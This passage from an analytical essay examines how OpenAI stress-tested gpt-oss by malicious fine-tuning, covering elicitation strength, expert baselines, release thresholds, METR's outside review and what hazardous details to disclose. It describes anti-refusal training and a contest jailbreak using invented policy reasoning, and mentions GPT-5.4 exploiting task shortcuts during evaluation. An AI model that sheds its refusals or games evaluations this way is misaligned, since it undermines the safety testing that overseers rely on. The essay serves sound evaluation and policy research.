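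An outsider will find it harder to judge whether the tools were realistic, because the best tools change quickly. One workable standard is the best software anyone can download on the day of the test. If free software gets better results than the developer's own setup, the developer has simulated an attacker with worse tools than a hobbyist could get.

### How the gpt-oss test compares

OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss shows some of these signs clearly and lacks others.

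| Sign | What OpenAI reported | What is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Several methods | Reinforcement learning in both fields; supervised fine-tuning and other methods in cybersecurity | No second training method in biology |
| Repeated runs and settings | Some adjustment of settings in the anti-refusal training | The number of runs and how much they differed |
| Learning curve | A curve for one biology test | Curves for the biology protocol tests |
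| Refusals and skill | Scores at each stage; refusals near 0% | Little |
| Separate tests | Professional hacking challenges and unpublished biology questions | Some biology training data shared a source with the tests |
| Attempts and computing | Highest reasoning setting; 12 attempts at hacking challenges; majority votes in biology | Hundreds of attempts, which OpenAI estimated but did not run |
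| Tools | Web browser and command line | Specialist software and help from other models |
| General ability | Held up after anti-refusal training | Scores for the two specialised models |

The evidence on refusals is the strongest. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also took care in deciding when to stop the cybersecurity training. They used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, after removing those that overlapped with their other sets.

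The separation between training and test data was weaker in biology. The training data included DNA-cloning questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection that is also the source of ProtocolQA, one of the main tests. Any help this gave would have raised the score, so it doesn't undermine the finding that gpt-oss was poor at debugging protocols.

The main gap is the lack of repeated training runs. Wallace and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling test results, which shows how much a score might vary with different questions or attempts, but not how much it would have changed if they had trained the model again with another seed. Another gap is that the only learning curve tracks Gryphon Free Response, while OpenAI's conclusion in biology depended far more on the protocol tests.

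The large swings that Qi and colleagues found don't necessarily apply to gpt-oss. Their attacks were recovering knowledge that a defence had hidden, and one such defence, TAR, seems to have worked partly by making training unstable. OpenAI built no such defence into gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model was also about 26 points below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, and an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain a gap that wide. But a second training run could easily have reversed the order of gpt-oss and a rival two points away.

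In cybersecurity, the weakest part is the tools, since better software might have helped gpt-oss with the long tasks it failed at.

### Have outsiders got more out of gpt-oss?

The best check on OpenAI's attack would be for someone else to train gpt-oss further and try to get a higher score. There seems to be no published attempt at this in cybersecurity, although a brief search could easily have missed one. It is unclear whether anyone has tried in biology, where a group that succeeded might have good reason not to disclose it. Researchers have weakened gpt-oss's refusals for a few dollars, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's capability training was effective.

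Outsiders have trained other open-weight models in security. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights on records of successful attempts at capture-the-flag challenges. The researchers used at most two successes per challenge so that easy ones wouldn't dominate the training. They tested the models with an improved version of EnIGMA, a program that lets a model work through hacking tasks at a command line. OpenAI had also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions, but it used simpler tools and saw little benefit. Someone could apply the CTF-Dojo method and software to gpt-oss to see whether the combination works better.

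The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller model, whose developers used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on a mixture of security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks. The reinforcement learning raised scores on three security tests by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points, though the score on a test of security knowledge fell by 2.4 points. OpenAI tried both kinds of training on gpt-oss but does not describe a run that used one after the other.

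These gains are larger than any OpenAI got from gpt-oss in cybersecurity, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI missed something. The tests involved analysing threats and classifying software flaws, which are very different tasks from breaking into a network. OpenAI had also given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before the evaluation began, so the model probably had less room to improve.

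To settle the question, an outsider would have to start almost from scratch, because OpenAI did not release the weights of its fine-tuned models, and Wallace and colleagues deliberately described their training only in general terms. Someone with enough computing power could still train the public gpt-oss and test it on Cybench or ProtocolQA. A much higher score than OpenAI's would show that the original attack was too weak. A similar score would support OpenAI's result, but only if the new attack showed the same signs of effort.

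## What should the fine-tuned model be compared with, and what result should stop a release?

A fine-tuned model that answers 28% of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly could be harmless or alarming, depending on what it is compared with. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with human experts, its own closed model o3, and other open-weight models. A developer that can choose among these baselines can often find one that lets its model pass.

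### Human experts

An expert baseline gives a rough idea of whether a model could replace the specialist help that a novice lacks. It also stays the same when a competitor releases a better model. But the developer has to decide which measure of expert performance to use. On OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge test, gpt-oss beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus answers, so OpenAI could have called it either above or below expert level.

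Baselines can also change between reports. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card gives the average human score on a set of 350 virology questions as 40%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses a median expert score of 22.1% as the baseline for a set with the same description. OpenAI may have changed the questions, the experts or the calculation, but a model scoring 30% would be below the first baseline and above the second.

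### A closed model that the developer has already cleared

OpenAI had judged o3 below High, so if the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. This comparison is convenient because both models take the same tests and nobody has to decide which score is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues also used a helpful-only o3 to estimate what attackers could already get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

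Any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new model. METR pointed out that o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Weakness at debugging protocols therefore probably helped clear o3 and then gpt-oss. If that skill matters less to an attacker than OpenAI assumed, both conclusions are doubtful.

### Other open-weight models

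Comparing a model with other open-weight models gives an estimate of its marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

The quantity of interest is:

added capability = new model after fine-tuning − best rival after fine-tuning

OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss and compared its score with the rival's score without fine-tuning, which made gpt-oss's lead look larger. For instance, gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1-0528 by 7 points on Tacit Knowledge, but a web browser alone had added 8.4 points to gpt-oss's score. If DeepSeek had gained as much from a browser, it would have been slightly ahead.

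The mismatch therefore strengthens OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little risk. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that a rival model that beats gpt-oss despite the worse setup is probably more capable. But the mismatch also means that absolute risk was higher than it appeared, because the open models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

The next developer could easily make the opposite mistake by comparing its own model as released with OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, which would make its model look safer than it is. A rater should ask the developer to fine-tune and test both models in the same way. When the full attack is too expensive to repeat, the developer can at least remove the best rival model's refusals and give it the same tools as its own.

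Wallace and colleagues also noted that on most biology tests, some open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, though which model did so varied by test. Among the rivals, Qwen 3 Thinking scored highest on one of the four main tests, Kimi K2 on another and DeepSeek on the other two. Averaged over those tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 50%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek, the best single rival, and 48% for a hypothetical model with the rivals' best score on each test. The hypothetical model is a plausible comparison because an attacker can switch between models, but one model that is good at everything is easier to use.

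### How much a few points mean

Many of these gaps are too small to settle anything. The following arithmetic is the writer's own. OpenAI used 52 questions from TroubleshootingBench to compare models with experts, and the expert threshold was 36.4%. If a model answers each question once, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. With *p* = 0.364 and *n* = 52, the margin is about 13 percentage points, so a model that scored 36.4% could plausibly score from 23% to 50% on a much larger set of similar questions. The margin for the difference between two such models' scores is about 18 points if their errors are independent.

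An evaluator can reduce the noise by averaging several attempts and comparing two models on the same questions, since a hard question tends to be hard for both. This helps explain how Wallace and colleagues found a statistically significant lead of about 7 points on this test. But more attempts don't make the 52 questions more representative of laboratory work. The threshold is also unreliable, because the 80th percentile of 12 experts depends on the scores of a few people.

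By this formula, the fine-tuned gpt-oss score of 25.7% has a margin of about 12 points, so the top of its range is slightly above the expert threshold. The ProtocolQA result, based on 108 questions, is firmer because the top of its range is about 37%, still below the median expert's 42%.

A cautious developer would compare the top of the score's uncertainty range with the threshold. A wide range would then count against release, which would give the developer a reason to write longer tests. Near a score of 36%, a test would need about 990 questions to bring the margin of error down to 3 points.

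### The dispute over what counts as High

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published the paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry.

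Pre-registration means fixing the criteria before seeing the results. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. In the model card, OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR counted that recommendation as only partially addressed.

The main argument for fixed public thresholds is that a developer who sees the score first can set the limit just above it, perhaps without realising. A secret threshold prevents this only if someone outside the company can confirm what it was and when it was set. Developers can publish thresholds, as OpenAI has done for newer tests. In the GPT-5.5 card, it set 50% as the level of concern for identifying which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. For designing DNA sequences, it set the level at an 80% win rate against a freely available method.

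The argument for judgement is that tests measure danger imperfectly and go out of date. OpenAI revised its hacking challenges in July 2025 and has kept adding cyber ranges. A fixed rule can also be too lenient. If a model had to beat the 54% expert baseline on ProtocolQA to count as High in biology, neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.5 would qualify, yet OpenAI treated both as High. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert, although OpenAI tested it without a browser.

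These later decisions make it harder to accept that OpenAI keeps its criteria secret. Poor protocol debugging was a main reason for rating gpt-oss below High, but OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High even though it fell short of the same baseline. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as GPT-5.5's ability to analyse images and SecureBio's finding that a late version beat all expert scores on its question-based biology tests. But OpenAI's incentives also differ. It has to add safeguards to a hosted model it rates High, whereas rating gpt-oss High would probably have meant withholding the weights. Without the criteria, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

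OpenAI's approach to cybersecurity suggests a compromise. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes "canary thresholds" on three tests, covering hacking challenges, flaws in web applications and cyber ranges. If a model passes all three, OpenAI can't rule out that it has High capability, though passing doesn't prove that it does. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment, reports that the model completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, so the precaution may have been stricter than necessary.

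That strictness makes more sense for open weights, because a developer can relax safeguards on a hosted model later but can't withdraw a download. METR suggests that developers update concrete thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. Raters could ask for that, and also let developers use judgement to hold back a model that passes but not to release one that fails. This rule would delay some harmless models, but their developers could run better tests against newly registered thresholds and explain publicly why the first ones were wrong.

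### The ratchet

Suppose that the best open model scores 40 on some scale of danger and that a model gives novices serious help at 60. Every developer agrees to release only models that score at most 3 points above the best existing open model. After seven releases that each add 3 points, the best open model scores 61. Each developer truthfully reported a small marginal risk, and a short test could not have distinguished any of the increases from noise.

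The rule fails because each release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that repeated increases of this kind could take open models to High or even Critical, the level above it.

Still, marginal risk is worth considering. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, withholding a second one protects few people and deprives researchers and small companies of something useful. But if that argument applied above the danger threshold, once one developer released a model that crossed it, all the others could do the same. A fixed ceiling prevents this. Below the ceiling, a developer could compare its model with both today's best open model and the best one from a year earlier. With a release every two months, as in the example, the yearly comparison would show a rise of 18 points.

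Neither comparison solves the problem of a careless developer who has already released a model above the ceiling. A careful developer could then argue for an exception, but it should have to show that the rival's model is at least as dangerous as its own under the same attack.

### Why a pass expires

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little to existing open models has held up, because stronger open models have since appeared and its marginal risk has fallen. OpenAI's estimate of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss is less reliable, because tools and training methods keep improving. The August 2025 baselines are also of little use for deciding whether to release a new frontier model.

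That same month, OpenAI decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, OpenAI still placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High, but it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. GPT-5.5 was High in both areas in April. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three models in the new family, including the cheapest, were also High in both areas by July. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra.

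A developer could still clear a weak model by showing that it stays below o3 after fine-tuning. If the developer of a stronger model switched to a newer reference and reported that its model is less capable than GPT-5.5, that would provide little reassurance, because OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 only with the safeguards it requires for a High model.

### Where the strongest open models stand

In cybersecurity, the best open models have reached the level of closed models near OpenAI's High threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June 2026 model, on 70 narrow hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in this area. It did less well on long simulated attacks, where it matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI made no special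 effort to elicit the models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated the open ones.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 well behind the newest closed models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5. CAISI did not test a version with its refusals trained out, or one given capability training. Removing refusals would probably have changed this score little, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked.

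Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out a month later. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. This doesn't prove that Kimi K3 meets OpenAI's definition of High, which mentions "reasonably hardened targets". But an attacker can keep trying, and one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 44%.

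Z.ai then released GLM-5.3. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, and that every gain came from further training of the same base model. By contrast, OpenAI's security training of gpt-oss barely helped. A small group without a developer's resources might not match Z.ai's gains. But a test of GLM-5.2 that left out heavy capability training would have badly underestimated what a well-resourced team could make from it. Z.ai delayed the new model's weights by two weeks because it considered the model so capable, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published them on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

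There is much less public evidence in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a SaferAI evaluation that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. OpenAI had begun treating models as High in biology almost a year before GLM-5.2 appeared, so GLM-5.2 is probably at least as capable in biology as the first of those models. A developer releasing a similar model today should assume that it might be High until a strong fine-tuning test indicates otherwise.

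The closed models have since moved further ahead. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range. The open models AISI tested in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the closed ones. If that lag holds, someone could publish weights with similar abilities by about mid-2027.

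## What does outside review of the test add?

A developer that fine-tunes its own model to see how dangerous it could become also picks the training data, the tests and the score that counts as safe. Outsiders can check those choices, but a developer could describe anything from an hour's conversation to a separate attack on the model as "external review". The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published the day before gpt-oss, names the main kinds. In confirmation, outsiders check whether the developer tested properly and drew conclusions that the evidence supports. In robustness work, they test the model with their own methods. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum, whose members are AI companies, presents these categories as descriptions of current practice, not as standards.

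### Four kinds of outside involvement

In the least demanding kind of outside review, an outsider reads the plan for an adversarial fine-tuning evaluation before training starts and suggests changes. This is supplementation if a specialist helps design the test, and otherwise a very early form of confirmation. The outsider has no results to check at this stage, but the Frontier Model Forum considers reviews most valuable then because the developer can still change the design.

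In a methodology review, the outsider examines how the developer designed and ran the test, usually from documents, data and transcripts. A reviewer might notice that a biology test measures general microbiology and little that is specific to making a weapon, or that a capture-the-flag exercise mostly tests puzzle-solving. According to the Forum, this kind of review can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. A broader version, which the Forum calls a holistic review, also covers the reasoning from the scores to the decision.

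The developer can also do the training itself and let outsiders test the fine-tuned model, either by repeating the developer's tests or by using their own. This kind of hands-on work can change a result a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR's tests of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts. But if the developer trained the model badly, outside tests of it will also understate the danger.

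Outside reviewers can check the training directly only by doing the fine-tuning themselves. In the Forum's terms, this is robustness work, and the closest category is adversarial testing, although the Forum's examples of that all involve prompting a model. The result depends on the reviewers' skill and budget. A weak outside attack is as falsely reassuring as a weak internal one, so a careful review of the methodology can be more useful than a weak outside attack.

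OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss rather than independent tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for worst-case training, so independent tests probably wouldn't have revealed much about the worst case.

That is a good reason not to expect an outsider to match a seven-figure attack, but a weaker reason for having no outside fine-tuning at all. OpenAI could have let a reviewer choose the data and settings for a few runs on OpenAI's computers, and small supervised runs cost tens of dollars in computing. Companies usually hesitate to give outsiders their weights for fear of a leak, but a developer that plans to publish the weights within weeks has much less to lose. A leak would matter mainly if the test then showed that the model was too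 dangerous to publish.

### What OpenAI showed METR

OpenAI sent METR and the other reviewers an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. The transcripts and the preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the company had put through malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers could also question the paper's authors in an hour-long session, according to OpenAI.

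METR writes that OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the recommendations. METR read the published paper afterwards but does not report seeing any transcripts from the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It calls its work a methodology review, which is accurate for the o4-mini experiments, but for gpt-oss the work was closer to commenting on a plan. Because the review came first, the reviewers could influence the attack, but they couldn't have noticed if the later training had gone wrong, for instance because a run was unstable.

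OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could suggest. A recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. This time limit is shorter than the EU Code's 20 business days and would have ruled out, for example, a long laboratory trial with novices. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited suggestions about safeguards.

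### The 17 recommendations

METR made seven recommendations on elicitation, six on additional tests and one on safeguards, and asked for three other pieces of information. It marked six of these 17 items as urgent.

| What METR urgently asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| More checks on the reliability of ProtocolQA, the test of debugging laboratory protocols | Fixed faults that had inflated scores, then retested all the models |
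| Biology training data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Plots showing how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing per question | Published a plot for one biology test, by METR's account |
| The computing power, skill and data assumed for attackers with few resources | Described its simulated attacker in the paper |
| Refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and which failures came from refusals | Published scores for a version with anti-refusal training only, and described that training |
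| Clear criteria for rating a model High, and a reason for including ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last, which led to the dispute over thresholds, as partially addressed. Its verdict on the plots is generous, since it had asked for them in both fields but cites only one. OpenAI says it added plots for both, and Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts at hacking challenges.

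OpenAI was less responsive to the 11 recommendations that METR hadn't marked as urgent, implementing three by METR's count. It ran two of the six additional tests that METR suggested, counting both urgent and non-urgent ones. New tests take time to build, and the deadline was short. METR describes only the urgent items in its post, so readers can't judge how much the omissions mattered.

### Eight or nine?

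By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17 recommendations. METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine, but the nine in the card is a different count. OpenAI wrote there that it had acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent.

METR may have misread that figure, or OpenAI may have given METR a separate count, since it told METR privately which recommendations it had adopted. OpenAI lists the criteria for High among the items it implemented, and counting that item in full would raise METR's total from eight to nine. The public documents don't show which explanation is right.

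OpenAI's other totals don't match METR's either. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But METR marked only six as urgent, so the other reviewers would have had to make six urgent recommendations to reach OpenAI's urgent total, which is more than they made altogether. OpenAI must have grouped or labelled the items differently.

These discrepancies are minor, but they would matter to a rater who wanted to score the share of advice a developer adopted. That share is 47%, 50% or 75%, depending on which of the three counts the rater uses. It would be a poor measure anyway, because a reviewer can raise it by asking for easy changes. The card's list of implemented recommendations has ten entries, and roughly half of them concern how OpenAI explained or reported its work, which helps readers but doesn't make the attack stronger.

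### The other reviewers

The other two reviewers OpenAI names are SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies how well AI agents can hack. OpenAI doesn't say who made which recommendation. Besides the changes that METR describes, OpenAI switched to the latest version of a virology test, explained its expert baselines more clearly, tried a stronger setup for the cybersecurity tests, and checked its training settings with colleagues.

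OpenAI also explained why it had turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA. Another was to give the model several attempts on every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little benefit from doing it for the rest.

The third recommendation was to estimate what an attacker could achieve by using a closed model and switching to an open one whenever the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real attacks. That is a fair objection to those questions, but the scenario is realistic, and different questions might have captured it. These three recommendations probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR reports that OpenAI at least partially addressed all the urgent ones METR made.

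SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned biology model, and its results were somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's own. Wallace and colleagues say they ran the question-based tests with SecureBio, so the testing was only partly independent. SecureBio's testing was still the most hands-on outside work on the model.

In the card, OpenAI describes no outside tests of the cybersecurity model. For GPT-5, which it released the same month, OpenAI arranged outside tests in areas including hacking, laboratory planning and deception, and gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards. GPT-5 was a more capable model, which partly justifies the difference. But OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-5 if the testers had missed something, which it can't do with a model whose weights it has released.

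### What the review improved, and its limits

Outside review most clearly improved the evidence on debugging protocols. OpenAI corrected a test that had overstated the models' ability, trained gpt-oss to debug protocols, and added a second test, TroubleshootingBench. Without these changes, a sceptic could have attributed the model's low score to a lack of training in that skill, and OpenAI would have had only one protocol test.

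The reviewers may not deserve all the credit, because Wallace and colleagues already knew from early experiments that the model was weakest at this skill and might have trained it on that skill without the advice. OpenAI, though, credits the reviewers' feedback with changing the final fine-tuning process.

The conditions of the review make it less useful as public evidence. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR says this didn't change its conclusions. However, it disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. The removed reference was in METR's discussion of the criteria for High, the subject of its main remaining complaint.

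OpenAI has since published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. In one, testers may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model is confidential. OpenAI never released its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, so under such a contract, an outside tester's findings about them could stay confidential even after the ordinary gpt-oss became public. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and METR's terms may have been different.

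METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to judge whether the reasons behind the thresholds were valid. A developer can't fairly cite a review like this as outside approval of the release.

METR published its post on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. It had advised OpenAI early enough to affect the test, but until the post appeared, the public had only OpenAI's summary of what the reviewers had asked for and how the company had responded.

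### How independent should a reviewer be?

The EU Code requires an "independent external" evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would clearly fail this standard, but a single fee is harder to judge. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

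The Code's definition covers how evaluators reach their conclusions but not whether they can publish them. An evaluator could meet the definition and still need the developer's permission to tell anyone what it found.

Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to solving this problem because it will require large developers to publish redacted versions of their yearly audits. Latham & Watkins points out that California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties. But an Illinois developer could still redact too much. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

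The Illinois auditors will also lack an agreed way to judge a fine-tuning test. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), they must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards offer little help in deciding whether an attack used good enough data, and the Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities didn't exist. The European think tank interface has proposed that the EU accredit evaluators, which would at least give raters a way to check the evaluators' competence.

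Many open-weight models may fall outside the Illinois law anyway. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026). OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations per second at best:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations

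That is less than a tenth of the Illinois threshold, so a rater can't count on these audits to cover models like gpt-oss.

A rating could adopt the Code's rule against dependence and the Illinois ban on pay that depends on the result, and add a rule about publication. Under that rule, the developer could remove trade secrets and hazardous details from a review, but not criticism. The reviewer could state what kind of material the developer had removed and whether the removal affected the conclusions. METR's footnote comes close to this, but METR published it with OpenAI's approval, not as a right.

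Banning nondisclosure agreements would probably do more harm than good, because developers would then show reviewers much less. The Forum allows "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" to carry out open-ended assessments. These assessors may do excellent work, but a rater should count it as part of the developer's own testing, not as outside review.

### Can testing after release replace review before it?

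Anyone can attack an open-weight model after its release, without a contract, a deadline or the developer's approval. Far more people can test it than before release, and they can keep trying as tools improve. The Forum concedes that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after a model is in use.

ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, describes a public contest to find flaws in OpenAI's gpt-oss. In one project, entrants got around the model's rules by adding made-up reasoning about an invented policy to a request. The contest used the smaller gpt-oss-20b, whereas OpenAI had fine-tuned the 120b version. Attacks like this one expose weaknesses in the released model's behaviour, but they don't show how capable it could become with further training.

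Nobody is obliged to run the more expensive test after release or report the result. If someone publishes an alarming result, the developer can use it when building its next model, and other people can strengthen their defences. But attackers can read the result too, and they will already have the weights.

Public testing is therefore a useful check on the developer's work but cannot replace a review before release. A developer could get some benefits of both by giving several outside teams the weights a few weeks early and letting them fine-tune the model under agreed publication terms. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, so a short wait is feasible even for a company in a competitive market. Two weeks is enough for many cheap attacks, though not for a large reinforcement learning project. If a team pushed the model past a threshold, the developer could still keep the weights private.

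## What should a developer publish about the test, and what may it withhold?

A rater can give credit only for evidence that the developer shows to the public or to someone the rater trusts. But a full account of an adversarial fine-tuning test would include working instructions for making the model more dangerous, and anyone who had downloaded the model could follow them.

Researchers call such details an information hazard. They use the term attention hazard for publicity that points people toward a harmful possibility they might have overlooked. OpenAI's gpt-oss results include a mild example because they show which free model scored highest on written questions about creating a biological threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, would allow this disclosure. It advises evaluators not to draw undue attention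 to vulnerable models but lets them name one that is already public, partly so that security experts can respond.

### Sorting the disclosures

The Forum divides information about biology tests into three tiers. Developers can publish the research question, the general methods, the main findings and the study's limitations. They should share detailed methods and fully specified threat models only with trusted experts, government agencies and other developers. Specific training data and exploitable weaknesses should stay with the few parties that have to deal with the risk.

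The Forum puts the details of fine-tuning in the trusted tier, though it acknowledges that many experts wanted developers to publish them. It suggests that developers could publicly state their general approach and how much effort they made, for example in hours. Its reasons for keeping training data private include commercial secrecy as well as misuse, so a rater shouldn't treat these tiers as the limit of what is safe to publish.

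*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. For full credit, a developer has to describe any fine-tuning data it used. It may leave out hazardous details if it shows them to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in its report. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a clear account of a poor test could still score well.

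The following table applies this guidance to adversarial fine-tuning, roughly in order of danger. The judgements of value and danger are the writer's own.

| Disclosure | Value to a rater | Danger if public | What OpenAI published about gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | Low by itself | Negligible | Yes |
| Risk areas covered | Moderate | Negligible | Yes, with a reason for leaving out self-improvement |
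| Computing actually used | High | Low | Nothing |
| Assumed attacker | High | Low | Skills, data access and a seven-figure computing budget |
| Thresholds | High | Low | Expert baselines, but not the criteria for High |
| Scores with error margins | High | Low | Yes, but nothing on how repeated training runs varied |
| Categories of data | High | Low to moderate | Yes, but no sizes for the biology data |
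| Methods tried | High | Low to moderate | Yes, in outline |
| Failed attempts | High | Low to moderate | Several in cybersecurity, one in biology |
| Training recipe | High | High | Withheld |
| Harmful training data | Moderate | High | Its own data withheld; public sets named |
| Fine-tuned weights | High | Very high | Withheld |

Disclosure and security conflict mainly over the fine-tuning recipe, the harmful data and the weights. Publishing everything else would give a rater most of the necessary evidence and help an attacker very little. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar point using the example of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not how to synthesise the drug.

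An item's danger also depends on how detailed it is. A developer can safely state that its imagined attacker has $1 million and two biologists. It shouldn't name the pathogen they would choose and the step at which they would need help. Publishing failed attempts could save an attacker some money, but those attempts are among the best evidence that the developer tried hard. OpenAI's failures involved well-known methods, such as taking the most common answer from several copies of the model, so reporting them revealed little.

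Both sets of guidance were written for biology or chemistry, although McCaslin and colleagues expect their standard to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Some cybersecurity training data is less sensitive. OpenAI could publish the number of its capture-the-flag challenges and a chart of their categories because the challenges came from open competitions. A test that uncovered a flaw in real software would be more sensitive, since the usual practice is to tell the people who can fix the flaw before telling the public.

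The Forum suggests that developers could share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Waiting works less well for a fine-tuning recipe because a developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The recipe will work just as well on those copies a year later, and it may also work on newer models.

### What OpenAI left out

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that describing their procedure could help attackers. They judged transparency worth the risk because they gave only high-level details, such as the use of reinforcement learning with a web browser. They also kept the fine-tuned weights private. They gave no separate reason for this, but releasing the weights would have let an attacker skip the training.

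This reasoning doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't publish how much computing it used. Neither the paper nor the model card says how many chip-hours OpenAI used for the attack, as distinct from the imagined attacker's budget. Wallace and colleagues plot one biology score against training steps, but a reader can't work out the chip-hours from that curve.

What OpenAI published is consistent with spending $30,000 or $3 million, and the low scores would be much more reassuring after the larger attack.

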